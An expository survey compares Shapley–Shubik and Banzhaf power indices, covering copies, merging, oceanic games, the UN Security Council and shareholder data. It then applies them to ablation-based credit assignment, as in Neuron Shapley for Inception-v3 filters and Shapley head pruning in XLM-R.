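Ablating each component on the flip of a fair coin meets Penrose's conditions, but a network may not need a bare majority of its components, and the square-root law fails badly when it needs fewer or more. If any 26 of 101 components are enough, each one's Banzhaf index is C(100, 25)/2¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0000002, while its Shapley–Shubik index is still 1/101, or about 0.0099. A million coalitions drawn by fair coin flips would probably not include a single swing for a given component.

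### Adding copies

Duplication has a similar effect when only one component of a larger network has backups. Suppose component i gains r exact copies, and a copy adds nothing when another copy is already working. Each copy then matters only if the other r are off, so its curve becomes (1 − p)ʳ · fᵢ(p). At p = ½ this is βᵢ/2ʳ, and all r + 1 copies together have a Banzhaf total of

(r + 1) · βᵢ / 2ʳ

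The first extra copy leaves the total unchanged, because 2/2 = 1. The second reduces it to three quarters of the original value and the third to half. The total approaches zero as more copies are added.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, studied this problem for markets in training data, where a seller might submit the same data under several names to collect more money. They assumed diminishing returns, meaning that a player never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one contained in it. Under this assumption they proved that the seller's total Shapley value rises with every copy and approaches the score that the data would achieve alone. Their example has three players, one of whom adds 3 alone, 2 on average alongside one other player and 1 alongside both. Continuing the example to four copies gives:

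| Copies, including the original | Total Shapley value | Total Banzhaf value | Total leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 7/3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5/2 | 3/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 13/5 | 1 | 0 |

With more copies, the Shapley total approaches 3, the score the player gets on its own, even though none of the copies improves the full coalition. A Shapley score summed over a group of near-identical neurons therefore depends partly on the group's size.

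Han and colleagues also considered copies that differ slightly, which are more like backup components in a real network. If no such copy adds more than ε once another is working, r + 1 of them together earn at most (r + 1)ε more than exact copies would. The results for exact copies are therefore a good guide when the overlap is nearly complete.

A map of 50 customers and 20 possible sites for a facility illustrates the difference between Shapley and Banzhaf values. Each customer uses the best open site. Sites near many customers tended to have high Shapley values. Sites with high Banzhaf values tended to be near many customers and have few competing sites nearby.

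The rise in the Shapley total depends on diminishing returns, which networks often lack. Suppose heads A and B are both necessary for an answer, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/2. If A is then copied, B needs only one of the two. B is pivotal in four of the six orderings of the three heads, and A and its copy are pivotal in one each. The combined index of A and its copy is therefore 1/3, down from 1/2 for A alone, while B's index rises to 2/3. With r copies added, the total for A and its copies is 1/(r + 2), which approaches zero because they achieve nothing without B. The Banzhaf formula needs no assumption about diminishing returns, and the Banzhaf total for A is 1/2 both before and after the first copy is added.

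### Merging components

Merging is the reverse of splitting work among parts. A researcher who ablates two heads only as a pair has turned two players into one. For any coalition S of the remaining components, half of the fair coin tosses for each head leave the other head off and half leave it on. The average gains of heads i and j, given S, therefore add up to

½[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) + v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})] + ½[v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) + v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i})]

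= v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S)

The second line is the gain from the merged pair. When we average over S, the pair's Banzhaf value equals the sum of the two separate values. This property, called 2-efficiency, comes from a 1988 paper by Ehud Lehrer. In *Amalgamating players, symmetry and the Banzhaf value*, Casajus (2010) proved that only the Banzhaf value has this property and also credits any component that always adds a fixed amount with that amount.

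When two components are merged, the pair's Banzhaf index equals the sum of its members' indices, but its Shapley–Shubik index can be larger or smaller than the sum. If any two of three equal heads are enough to win, each head has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. Merging heads 1 and 2 creates a component that wins alone, so its index is 1 rather than 2/3. If all three heads are necessary, each again has an index of 1/3, but the merged pair and the remaining head are both necessary, so the pair's index is 1/2 rather than 2/3. The pair's Banzhaf index is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 in the first game and 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 in the second.

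The Banzhaf score of a block of two neurons is the sum of their individual scores. This does not hold in general for larger blocks, because each merger changes the game in which the next one takes place. In the first three-head game, merging heads 1 and 2 turns head 3 into a dummy, and its Banzhaf index falls from 1/2 to 0. Merging all three gives a component with an index of 1, although the original indices add up to 3/2.

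The sum of the components' Banzhaf indices can be much smaller or much larger than the index of the block they form. If a block contains twelve neurons and any one of them is enough for the answer, their indices add up to 0.006, but the block as a single component has an index of 1. If the block instead contains 101 neurons that decide by majority, their indices add up to about 8, and the block's index is again 1. *Annexations and alliances* discusses similar cases in political voting, where a bloc has less power than its members had in total before joining.

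A researcher who scores individual neurons in one part of a network and whole heads in another could find that the heads rank higher only because each neuron has many backups. Scoring the neurons as one block could reverse the ranking without any change to the network. In *Dimensions of Power*, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn that scores from different groupings are not directly comparable. They add that a group can score highly either because its members work well together or because several of them are important individually.

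The Owen value is an alternative that keeps the individual neurons but uses the groups when assigning credit. It applies the Shapley formula first between groups and then within each group. In the three-head majority game, putting heads 1 and 2 in one group gives them 1/2 each and leaves head 3 with 0. The credits within a group now add up to the group's Shapley value, but the Owen value gives up symmetry. Head 3 has the same function as the other two heads and loses its credit only because of how the researcher drew the groups.

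### Positive credit and necessity

Two papers from 2026 argue that a positive Shapley value does not show that a component is necessary. Lei You (2026), in *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, gives the simplest example, in which the players are two whole models that respond identically to every input. Either model alone scores 1, and the two together also score 1. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, yet an operator could switch off either one without lowering the score.

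The researcher You proposes instead measuring the part of a model's behaviour that no weighted mixture of the other models can reproduce. In a simulation with a dominant model, its clone and a specialist, the clone received a high Shapley value and the specialist a low one. The new measure gave the clone a score near zero and the specialist the highest score.

The example is an equally strong objection to the Banzhaf value, which is also 1/2 for each model, but it does not show that either index is wrong. Each model is redundant only while the other remains, so one of them has to be kept. The leave-one-out effect is 0 for both, although removing both would lose everything.

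Naudot and colleagues prove that, for both indices, the sign of a component's credit matches the effect of removing it from the full network if adding any component to any coalition raises the score. No voting game with two or more components can meet this condition, because its score has only two levels and so can rise only once. With graded scores, the condition fails whenever one component is a perfect backup for another. A credit of zero is also unreliable when components can do harm, because gains and losses can cancel, as they did for Ghorbani and Zou's two neurons.

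Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, address redundancy by replacing the average in the Shapley value with the minimum, so a component's score is its smallest gain over all the coalitions it could join. In their example, three variables form a chain in which the first influences the second, the second influences the third, and only the third directly influences the outcome. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, although the first two variables add no information once the third is known. The minimum gains are 0, 0 and 1, so MinShap selects only the third variable. Both of You's identical models would also score 0.

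The method depends on null monotonicity, which means that if a component adds nothing to one coalition, it also adds nothing to any larger coalition containing it. Under this condition, and if no gain is negative, the minimum is zero exactly when the leave-one-out effect is zero. Estimates from many coalitions can be more stable than a direct measurement of the leave-one-out effect. In linear-model simulations with 20 input variables, the sets of variables that MinShap selected in different runs had an average overlap of 0.98, compared with 0.71 for the leave-one-out method.

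Zheng and Raskutti justify the condition for statistical variables with causal assumptions. For heads and other network components, they have to assume that these act fairly independently when some are ablated. They warn that the condition may fail in circuits with strong redundancy, nonlinear interactions or components that change their behaviour after an ablation, as happens in self-repair.

It fails easily in k-of-n games. Whenever k is at least 2, a component adds nothing to an empty coalition but produces a win when exactly k − 1 others are working, so its minimum gain is 0. This matches the leave-one-out effect if the network has spare components, but not if k = n, where MinShap gives every component 0 even though all n are indispensable. In any voting game, the minimum is above zero only for a component that wins alone and holds a veto, which means no other component affects the answer.

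## One strong component among many weak ones

Both indices divide the credit equally among equal components, but they can divide it very differently when one component outweighs the others.

Game theorists model such cases as oceanic games, in which a few large voters hold fixed shares of the weight and a vast number of tiny voters hold the rest. The usual example is a company with a few major shareholders and thousands of minor ones. *Values of Large Games II* (Milnor and Shapley, 1978) called the tiny voters an "ocean" because they have no order or cohesion. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) examined the Banzhaf index in games with many small voters and reported "striking differences" from the Shapley–Shubik index.

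### The limits for one large voter

Suppose one voter holds a share a of the total weight, with a below one half. Many equal small voters hold the remaining 1 − a, and the quota is one half. If a fraction x of the small voters are in a coalition, they bring a weight of (1 − a)x. The large voter has a swing when this weight is below ½ but no more than a short of it, which means that

(½ − a)/(1 − a) ≤ x < ½/(1 − a)

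This window has its centre at x = ½ and a width of a/(1 − a).

For the Shapley–Shubik index, the large voter is equally likely to have any position in the order, so x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that x falls in the window is the window's width, and the index tends to

φ = a/(1 − a)

For the Banzhaf index, each small voter joins on the toss of a fair coin. With n small voters, x has a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). As n grows, the random choices cancel out and x settles at the centre of the window, so the large voter almost always has a swing:

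β → 1

This limit is the same for every a above zero. When a is smaller, it takes more small voters to get close to the limit, because the edges of the window lie √n · a/(1 − a) standard deviations from its centre.

Napel describes a shortcut for games with several large voters. If each voter flips a fair coin, the small voters split almost exactly in half by weight, so one can leave them out, lower the quota by half of their combined weight, and count the swings among only the large voters. With a single large voter of weight a, the lowered quota is ½ − (1 − a)/2 = a/2, which that voter meets alone.

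The Shapley–Shubik limit depends on the large voter arriving at a uniformly random time. Hart found in *Values of Mixed Games* that games with both large voters and an ocean generally have infinitely many values, which correspond to different ways of placing the large voters within the ocean. In the game above, a large voter that always arrived after exactly half of the ocean would get all the credit.

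Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz proved a similar contrast in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*. Their result does not rely on limits and applies to games in which every small voter has one vote. The combined Shapley–Shubik index of the large voters is never more than twice their share of the votes, whatever the quota. The Banzhaf index has no such bound. In their example, one voter has 3,200 votes, 64,000 others have one vote each, and the quota is half of the total. The large voter holds 1/21 of the votes and has a Shapley–Shubik index of about 0.05, but its absolute and normalised Banzhaf indices are both almost exactly 1.

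### A component with a tenth of the weight

The same thing happens with far fewer components. Suppose one component of a network has 10% of the weight, 1,000 equal components share the other 90%, and the quota is 50%. In whole numbers, the large component has a weight of 1,000, each small one has a weight of 9, and the quota is 5,000. Reaching the quota takes 445 small components if the large one works and 556 if it does not, so the large component can replace 111 small ones.

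In a random order, the number of small components ahead of the large one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. The large component is pivotal if this number is from 445 to 555, which covers 111 of the 1,001 possibilities. Its Shapley–Shubik index is therefore 111/1,001, or 11.1%, and each small component gets about 0.089%.

The large component's Banzhaf index is the chance that 1,000 fair coins leave between 445 and 555 small components working, which is 0.9996. A small component has a swing in two cases. Either the large component works along with exactly 444 of the other 999 small ones, or it does not work and exactly 555 of them do. The two cases contain equally many coalitions, so the small component's index is

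2 · C(999, 444) / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000526

The small components' indices add up to about 0.053, and the large component's normalised index is 0.9996/(0.9996 + 0.0526), or 95.0%.

| | Share of weight | Shapley–Shubik | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large component | 10% | 11.1% | 0.9996 | 95.0% | 0 |
| Each small component | 0.09% | 0.089% | 0.00005 | 0.005% | 0 |
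| All small components, added up | 90% | 88.9% | 0.053 | 5.0% | 0 |

The component with 95% of the normalised Banzhaf power is neither necessary nor sufficient. If a researcher ablates only that component, the small components still have a total weight of 9,000, and the network could also lose 444 of them before it failed. The large component alone has a weight of 1,000, which is only a fifth of the quota.

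The Banzhaf index still correctly describes a network in which coin tosses have switched off about half of the small components. That network gives the right answer 99.98% of the time with the large component and 0.02% of the time without it. The index is misleading only if a reader takes it as a description of the intact network or as the component's share of the work.

### The UN Security Council

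The Shapley–Shubik index gives the permanent members of the UN Security Council a larger share of the voting power than the Banzhaf index does. The Council has five permanent members and ten others. Under the UN Charter, a non-procedural resolution needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members. The same game describes a network that needs five particular heads and at least four of ten others to work.

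Felsenthal and Machover (2014), in *Voting Power in the UN Security Council*, set out the Banzhaf count. A winning coalition contains the five permanent members and at least four of the others, so the number of winning coalitions is

210 + 252 + 210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 848

Each permanent member has a swing in all 848 winning coalitions, because no coalition can win without it. A non-permanent member has a swing only when it joins all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine non-permanent members, which gives C(9, 3) = 84 swings. The total is 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080 swings. Each permanent member therefore has a normalised index of 848/5,080, or 16.7%, and each non-permanent member has 84/5,080, or 1.65%.

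For the Shapley–Shubik index, a non-permanent member is pivotal when it comes ninth, after the five permanent members and three of the other nine. Those eight can come in 8! orders and the six remaining members in 6!, so the index is

84 · 8! · 6! / 15! ≈ 0.00186

This leaves 98.1% for the permanent members, or 19.6% each.

| | Shapley–Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Each permanent member | 19.6% | 16.7% |
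| Each other member | 0.19% | 1.65% |
| Five permanent members together | 98.1% | 83.5% |
| Ratio of a permanent to another member | 105 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

These figures follow the Charter as written, but since 1946 the Council has not treated a permanent member's abstention as a veto. Felsenthal and Machover repeated the Banzhaf calculation assuming that a permanent member is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain, which they admit is debatable. Each permanent member's normalised index fell to 10.4%, and each other member's rose to 4.8%. This left the permanent members with 52% of the power in total, so the treatment of abstention made more difference than the choice of index.

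### The share of credit at each keep probability

Both results follow from the curves of expected gains. Since the gains add up to the slope f′(p), component i's share of the total gain at a keep probability of p is

sᵢ(p) = fᵢ(p) / f′(p)

The normalised Banzhaf index is this share at p = ½. The Shapley–Shubik index is the integral of sᵢ(p) · f′(p) over all keep probabilities p. It is therefore a weighted average of the share, with the most weight on the keep probabilities where the expected score rises fastest.

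For the network with one large component, the share changes abruptly near the middle:

| Keep probability | Large component's expected gain | Small components' total expected gain | Large component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.17 | 1% |
| 0.444 | 0.50 | 11.3 | 4% |
| 0.47 | 0.95 | 3.2 | 23% |
| 0.50 | 0.9996 | 0.053 | 95% |

The figures are the same at the mirror-image probabilities of 0.53, 0.556 and 0.60. With a very large number of small components, the expected score is 0 until p reaches 4/9, because too few small components are on to win even with the large one. At 4/9, enough are on to win with the large one's help, and the score jumps to 4/9, the chance that the large component is on. The score then equals p until p reaches 5/9, where the small components can win by themselves and the score jumps to 1. The two jumps account for 8/9 of the rise, and the small components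 get the credit for them. The large component gets the credit for the remaining 1/9, which comes between the jumps. The Banzhaf index measures the gains at p = 1/2, midway between the jumps, where the small components almost never have a swing.

In the Security Council, p is the chance that each member votes yes:

| Keep probability | Permanent members' total expected gain | Other members' total expected gain | Permanent members' share |
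|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 83.5% |
| 0.7 | 1.19 | 0.04 | 97% |
| 0.9 | 3.28 | 0.0004 | 99.99% |

A resolution passes only 2.6% of the time at p = 0.5 and 17% of the time at p = 0.7, so most of the rise comes at higher values of p. At those values, the ten other members will almost certainly provide the four votes needed, and only a veto is likely to block a resolution. The Shapley–Shubik index depends mainly on this range. The Banzhaf index is calculated at p = 0.5, where the ten members may still provide too few votes.

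So neither index always concentrates credit more than the other. The normalised Banzhaf index gives a component more credit than the Shapley–Shubik index does if the component's share at keep probability p = ½ is above its average share over the keep probabilities where the score rises, and less if it is below.

In *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, Abe (2026) uses the Security Council ratios to argue that concentration needs its own measure, because critics of a voting rule could otherwise choose the index that makes it look most unequal. Abe starts with the minimal winning coalitions, which would lose if any member left. The Deegan–Packel index divides credit equally among the members of each such coalition and averages over the coalitions, which gives a ratio of only 2.5 to 1 in the Council. Abe's measure is the sum of the squares of the members' index values,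 and it rises when the same voters appear in many minimal winning coalitions. It is 0.081 for the Council, compared with 0.067 for 15 equal members.

Abe's measure has the opposite weakness in the network with one large component. When the large component is in a minimal winning coalition, it shares the credit equally with 445 small ones. Its weight is 111 times that of a small component, but its Deegan–Packel index is only 0.00125, compared with 0.00100 for a small one. The measure of concentration is therefore almost the same as for 1,001 equal components.

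### Weber's case against the Banzhaf index

In a 1979 Cowles Foundation discussion paper, Weber used ocean games to argue against measuring power in weighted voting with any index other than Shapley–Shubik. Weber assumed that an index describes each voter's expectations about when it will join a coalition. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, each voter expects to join at a random time, like everyone else, whereas under the Banzhaf index each expects to join exactly in the middle. The voters' expectations under Banzhaf are inconsistent with one another, so Weber objected to adding up their Banzhaf scores.

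In Weber's example, three large voters have 40, 30 and 20 votes, many small voters share another 10, and the quota is 55. When the largest voter votes no and the other two large voters vote yes, the yes side needs 5 more votes, exactly half of the small voters' total, so the small voters decide the outcome. Their combined unnormalised Banzhaf index grows with the square root of their number, so the normalised indices of all three large voters tend to zero, even though they hold 90 of the 100 votes.

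Suppose the largest voter takes a tiny amount of weight from the ocean. The second and third voters then fall just short without the largest, and the normalised indices of the three large voters become 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. If the largest voter instead gives a tiny amount of weight to the ocean, any two of the three can win, and each has an index of 1/3. Giving weight away therefore raises the largest voter's normalised index from almost zero to 1/3. Weber called such points pitfalls.

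The fall to zero is slow. By the formulas above, the three large voters still have about 12% of the normalised power when the ocean contains 10,000 voters, and 1.4% when it contains a million. The absolute Banzhaf index behaves more sensibly, because it falls as the largest voter's weight falls. It is 3/4 after that voter takes weight from the ocean, 5/8 at the pitfall and 1/2 after the voter gives weight away. The example is a strong argument against the normalised index, but not against the absolute one.

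A pitfall can also occur at a quota of one half, if the large components can split into two sides of equal weight. Suppose the earlier network has a second component with 10% of the weight, and 1,000 small components share the remaining 80%. When only one of the two large components works, the network needs half of the small ones to work, and each small component is much more likely to have a swing. The sum of the small components' Banzhaf indices rises from 0.053 to 12.6.

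| | One large component | Two large components |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index of each | 11.1% | 10.9% |
| Absolute Banzhaf index of each | 0.9996 | 0.50 |
| Normalised Banzhaf index of each | 95.0% | 3.7% |

The normalised Banzhaf index of a component with 10% of the weight falls from 95% to 3.7% when the network gains a second component of the same weight. Together, the two components have 20% of the weight, 22% of the Shapley–Shubik power and 7% of the normalised Banzhaf power.

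Weber's premise about expectations does not apply to ablation experiments, because a researcher can estimate all the Banzhaf indices from one set of fair coin tosses. The sum of the absolute indices is then the average number of components that could each change the answer alone. This average is 1.05 with one large component and 13.6 with two. Dividing by it still produces unstable shares, because a small change in the weights can change the average that much.

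### Leech's study of shareholders

Dennis Leech reached the opposite conclusion using data on real companies in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (2002). Ocean games fit shareholder voting well, and there is some independent evidence about which shareholders control a company. Leech calculated the Shapley–Shubik and normalised Banzhaf indices for 444 large British companies in 1985 or 1986, none of which had a majority shareholder, with a quota of half the votes.

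Leech assumed that shareholders vote to control what a company does, so he shared Coleman's view of power as influence. Coleman also saw no reason to give very small and very large coalitions more weight than those in between. Leech accepted that neither index could describe a vote on how to divide the profits, because a minority shareholder with an index close to 1 would then seem able to take nearly all of them.

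The evidence on control came from case studies and expert opinion. In 1932, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means studied large American corporations and concluded that about 20% of the votes was usually enough for working control if the other shares were spread among many owners. The London Stock Exchange's rules defined a controlling shareholder as one with at least 30%. Leech therefore expected the largest shareholder's index to be close to 1 in almost all cases where the holding was above 30%, often when it was between 20% and 30%, sometimes when it was between 15% and 20%, and almost never when it was below 15%. He also expected the index to be lower if the second-largest holding was big.

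His data included only holdings above 0.25%. He therefore calculated each index twice, once with the remaining shares in blocks of 0.25% and once with them spread over an ocean. The results for blocks were:

| Largest holding | Companies | Median Shapley–Shubik | Shapley–Shubik above 0.9 | Median Banzhaf | Banzhaf above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40% | 19 | 0.72 | 3 | 1.00 | 18 |
| 30–40% | 30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.85 | 14 |
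| 20–30% | 85 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.37 | 7 |
| 15–20% | 42 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Under 15% | 268 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

The Shapley–Shubik index stayed close to a/(1 − a) or below it, where a is the largest holding as a fraction of the votes. The theory of oceanic games predicts this, and it meant the index could approach 1 only when the largest holding was close to half. The Banzhaf index varied much more between companies with similar largest holdings. At Sun Life, where the largest shareholder had 22.2% of the votes and the second had 3.5%, the largest had a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.28 and a Banzhaf index of 0.98. At Liberty, where the two largest shareholders had 22.6% each, the largest had a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.25, slightly lower than at Sun Life, but a Banzhaf index of 0.20, which was less than its share of the votes.

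Leech concluded that the data gave grounds to reject the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of shareholder power, but not the Banzhaf index. The comparison does favour Banzhaf, but that index did not fully meet his criteria either. It exceeded 0.9 in 32 of the 49 companies where the largest holding was over 30%, which falls short of "almost always", and in only 7 of the 85 where it was between 20% and 30%. Treating the remaining shares as an ocean raised these counts only to 33 and 14. Leech had allowed for exceptions where rival shareholders were strong, and some of the low scores were such cases. In the one company where a holding of over 40% did not give a Banzhaf index above 0.95, the second-largest shareholder had 32%.

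A more serious limitation is that Leech did not observe who controlled the 444 companies. He compared the indices with rules of thumb about the size of a holding, and those rules may reflect something other than the swings that the Banzhaf index counts. Berle and Means thought a large shareholder could gain control by persuading scattered owners to hand over their votes, whereas the Banzhaf index is calculated as if those owners vote independently and at random. The rules may also reflect low turnout, since Leech notes that shareholder meetings are often poorly attended. If only 40% of the other shares at Sun Life voted, the largest shareholder would have about 42% of the votes cast. With the other votes widely scattered, its Shapley–Shubik index would then be about 0.71 instead of 0.28.

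## Neuron Shapley and Shapley scores for attention heads

Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what fails after an injury, but they can learn little from a single lesion when another part can take over. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) used the Shapley value to address this problem in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. In their method, multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, they disable many combinations of elements and calculate each element's Shapley value from the results. They tried it on a computational model of a neurophysiological system and on data from experiments with reversible deactivation. A sequel, *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006), concerned networks that control artificial agents.

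Other researchers used Shapley values for pruning, which removes the parts a network can do without. A reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper named two earlier works that ranked internal neurons for this purpose, Florin Leon's *Optimizing Neural Network Topology Using Shapley Value* (2014) and *Analysing Neural Network Topologies* (Stier, Gianini and colleagues, 2018). In such work, a coalition may define a new architecture. *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that finding a single value v(S) can then require training a whole network. Ghorbani and Zou avoided this training by keeping the trained parameters fixed, which let them score a much larger model.

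### How Neuron Shapley works

Ghorbani and Zou's main experiment uses Inception-v3, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The players are its 17,216 filters, and the score is accuracy under mean ablation. Since an exact calculation would require scoring 2^17,216 coalitions, they estimated the values from random orders of the filters.

The algorithm starts with the intact network, ablates the filters one at a time in a random order and records the loss of accuracy at each step. The reverse of a random order is also random, so the average loss from ablating a filter, over many orders, is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou used a random batch of 128 images from a set of 25,000 for each order, and kept another 25,000 images to test the results.

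Two shortcuts reduce the computation. One is early truncation: once the network's accuracy falls below a threshold, the algorithm assigns a loss of zero to every filter that comes later in that order. The paper's appendices give different thresholds for Inception-v3, 20% in one and 10% in another. Both are far above the 0.1% accuracy of random guessing. The recorded losses in one order add up to the fall from full accuracy to roughly the threshold, so between 10 and 20 points of accuracy go uncredited.

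The other shortcut treats the filters as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who must decide which of many slot machines to try next. After each order, the algorithm calculates a confidence interval for every filter's value and finds the k-th largest estimate, with k = 100. It continues to sample a filter only if

lower bound + 0.0001 < 100th largest estimate < upper bound − 0.0001

Sampling stops for a filter once it is clearly inside or outside the top 100. In SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this rule used 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling. The values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988.

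Dividing an accuracy of 0.74 among 17,216 filters gives an average value of about 0.00004, less than half the tolerance of 0.0001. The method can therefore pick out unusually important filters, but its stopping rule does not guarantee a meaningful order among ordinary ones.

Even the edge of the top 100 is less certain than the rule suggests. With t samples of a filter's loss, a sample variance of s² and a failure probability of δ, the confidence interval extends on each side of the estimate by

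√(2s² · ln(2/δ) / t) + 7 · ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1))

The appendix on settings gives δ as 0.1, although the main text gives 0.05 for the SqueezeNet comparison. At 0.1, the second term of the confidence interval alone falls below 0.0001 only after about 70,000 samples. The Inception-v3 run used 3,000 orders, which leaves that term at 0.0023 or more, so by the published formula the run was too short to meet its own stopping rule. Ghorbani and Zou consider these intervals pessimistic, and the close match between their results and plain sampling on SqueezeNet supports this view. The main results do not depend on the intervals, because they come from removing the top filters and measuring the damage.

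### What happens when the top filters are removed

The damage was severe:

| Filters ablated in Inception-v3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Top 10 by Shapley value | 38% |
| Top 20 | 8% |
| Top 30 | About chance |
| 20 at random | No change |
| About 10% of all filters at random | Network no longer works |

Many of the top 100 filters were in early layers. Some responded to simple properties such as white areas or vertical stripes, while important filters in later layers responded to crowded scenes, colourful images or animals' eyes.

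The last row of the table comes from an appendix in which Ghorbani and Zou justify early truncation. They removed filters from each model in 100 random orders and plotted the accuracy. Inception-v3 failed after losing about a tenth of its filters, and SqueezeNet after losing about a fifth. A tenth of Inception-v3 is about 1,700 filters, so removing a random filter lowers accuracy by about 0.04 points on average over this range, compared with 3.6 points for each of the top ten. At that rate, removing 20 random filters would lower accuracy by less than a point, which is consistent with the finding that removing them changed nothing.

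A random tenth of the filters contains on average only three of the top 30, so the network's collapse probably depends on many lower-ranked filters too. This matters for whether the top 30 "dominate" the network.

The removal curve also determines which coalitions affect the scores. The Shapley value averages a filter's expected gain fᵢ(p) over all keep probabilities p, but if a network fails at p = 0.9, adding one filter barely changes its accuracy below that point. Nearly all of a filter's Shapley value in Inception-v3 therefore comes from coalitions that contain at least nine tenths of the network. The Banzhaf value, fᵢ(½), would be close to zero even for the top filters, because a half-ablated network has close to chance accuracy. Normalising these values would divide very small numbers by their sum, so sampling noise could easily determine the result.

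Ghorbani and Zou tested whether a network trained to work with missing filters would depend less on its highest-valued filters. They trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, randomly switching off each filter with probability 0.5 during training. Its accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 98.0% for the original. Its Shapley values were more concentrated around zero, and it still worked after losing almost half of its filters, starting with the lowest-valued. It also withstood the loss of top filters better than the original did, but removing all of the top 30 still destroyed its performance.

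Dropout does not train a network to cope with losing a particular set of 30 filters all at once. A typical training step switches off about 15 of them, and all 30 are off together only about once in a billion steps.

### Other scores and other rankings

The same algorithm can measure a filter's credit for something other than overall accuracy. For a single category, Ghorbani and Zou used recall, the share of that category's images that the network recognises. They left out the top 20% of filters for overall accuracy so that the remaining scores would favour filters specific to the category. Removing the 40 highest-scoring filters that remained sharply reduced recognition of the chosen category (carousels, zebras, police vans or dumbbells), while overall accuracy stayed intact. Recognition of the category fell further than when filters were removed according to the size of their weights, the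 size of their responses or their leave-one-out effects. The leave-one-out comparison is direct evidence that measuring a filter in many coalitions can reveal more than ablating it alone.

Ghorbani and Zou used negative Shapley values to repair a biased model. The model, a SqueezeNet that classified faces as male or female, was only 54.7% accurate on a test set's photographs of black women. They calculated the filters' Shapley values using accuracy on half of that test set, removed the filters with the most negative values and measured the result on the other half. Accuracy rose to 81.9% for black women and from 84.9% to 91.7% on average, with only a small loss on the original dataset.

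In another experiment, Ghorbani and Zou looked for the filters that an attacker exploits when making tiny changes to an image that cause a wrong answer. The score was the attacker's success rate minus accuracy on unaltered images. Ablating the top 16 filters cut the success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and accuracy on unaltered images from 74% to 67%. Attacks designed on other networks became 37% less successful on average. However, Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new attack.

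Their main rival was neuron conductance, which uses gradients to estimate how much of the output passes through a neuron as the input changes gradually from a baseline to a real image:

| Test | Neuron Shapley | Neuron conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to reduce Inception-v3 to chance | 30 | About 60 |
| Carousel recall without the top 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
| Carousel recall without the top 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
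| Average accuracy on the face test after repair | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Filters removed to stop the attack | 16 | 20 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images after stopping it | 67% | 53.2% |

A reviewer objected that the comparison on overall accuracy was unfair, because the Shapley values used 25,000 images and conductance only 100, fewer than one per category. The number of images can't explain the whole difference, since both methods had 25 images in the carousel test and half of the face test set in the repair. But 25 test images are very few, and a recall of 8% means the network recognised only two carousels.

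On a cluster of 100 machines, Shapley took 21 hours and conductance took 19. The reviewer thought conductance could run much faster with a better implementation.

### Attention heads

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, applied the algorithm to attention heads in XLM-R, a multilingual language model. Such models often get worse at each language as more languages are added. Held and Yang suspected that some heads help with particular languages but add noise when the model processes others. If so, these heads should have negative Shapley values for the languages where they add noise.

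They trained the model's base version, which has 144 heads, to do two tasks in English and then tested it in other languages. One task is to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other is to label each word's part of speech. The score was accuracy on 512 examples in the language of interest. Heads outside the coalition contributed nothing, which amounts to zero ablation.

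Held and Yang changed both of Ghorbani and Zou's shortcuts. They stopped sampling a head once its confidence interval lay entirely above zero, because they wanted only to find harmful heads. They also truncated each order when fewer than half of the heads remained, so that the scores would describe a mostly intact model. The resulting score is in effect an average of fᵢ(p) over keep probabilities from about ½ to 1. It belongs to the wider family of measures that Dubey, Neyman and Weber described but is not strictly the Shapley value.

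Removing the heads with negative scores improved accuracy on sentence pairs in all 15 languages, by an average of 1.59 points. For word labels, six of the 13 languages gained, and the other seven had no heads with negative scores. Held and Yang compared this with removing the same number of heads at random, or according to a gradient-based ranking that Michel and colleagues had proposed in 2019. Some of the results were:

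| Task and language | Heads removed | Intact model | Random | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, English | 4 | 84.1% | 81.5% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Sentence pairs, Chinese | 9 | 73.5% | 70.8% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| Sentence pairs, Swahili | 5 | 63.4% | 63.5% | 63.1% | 63.8% |
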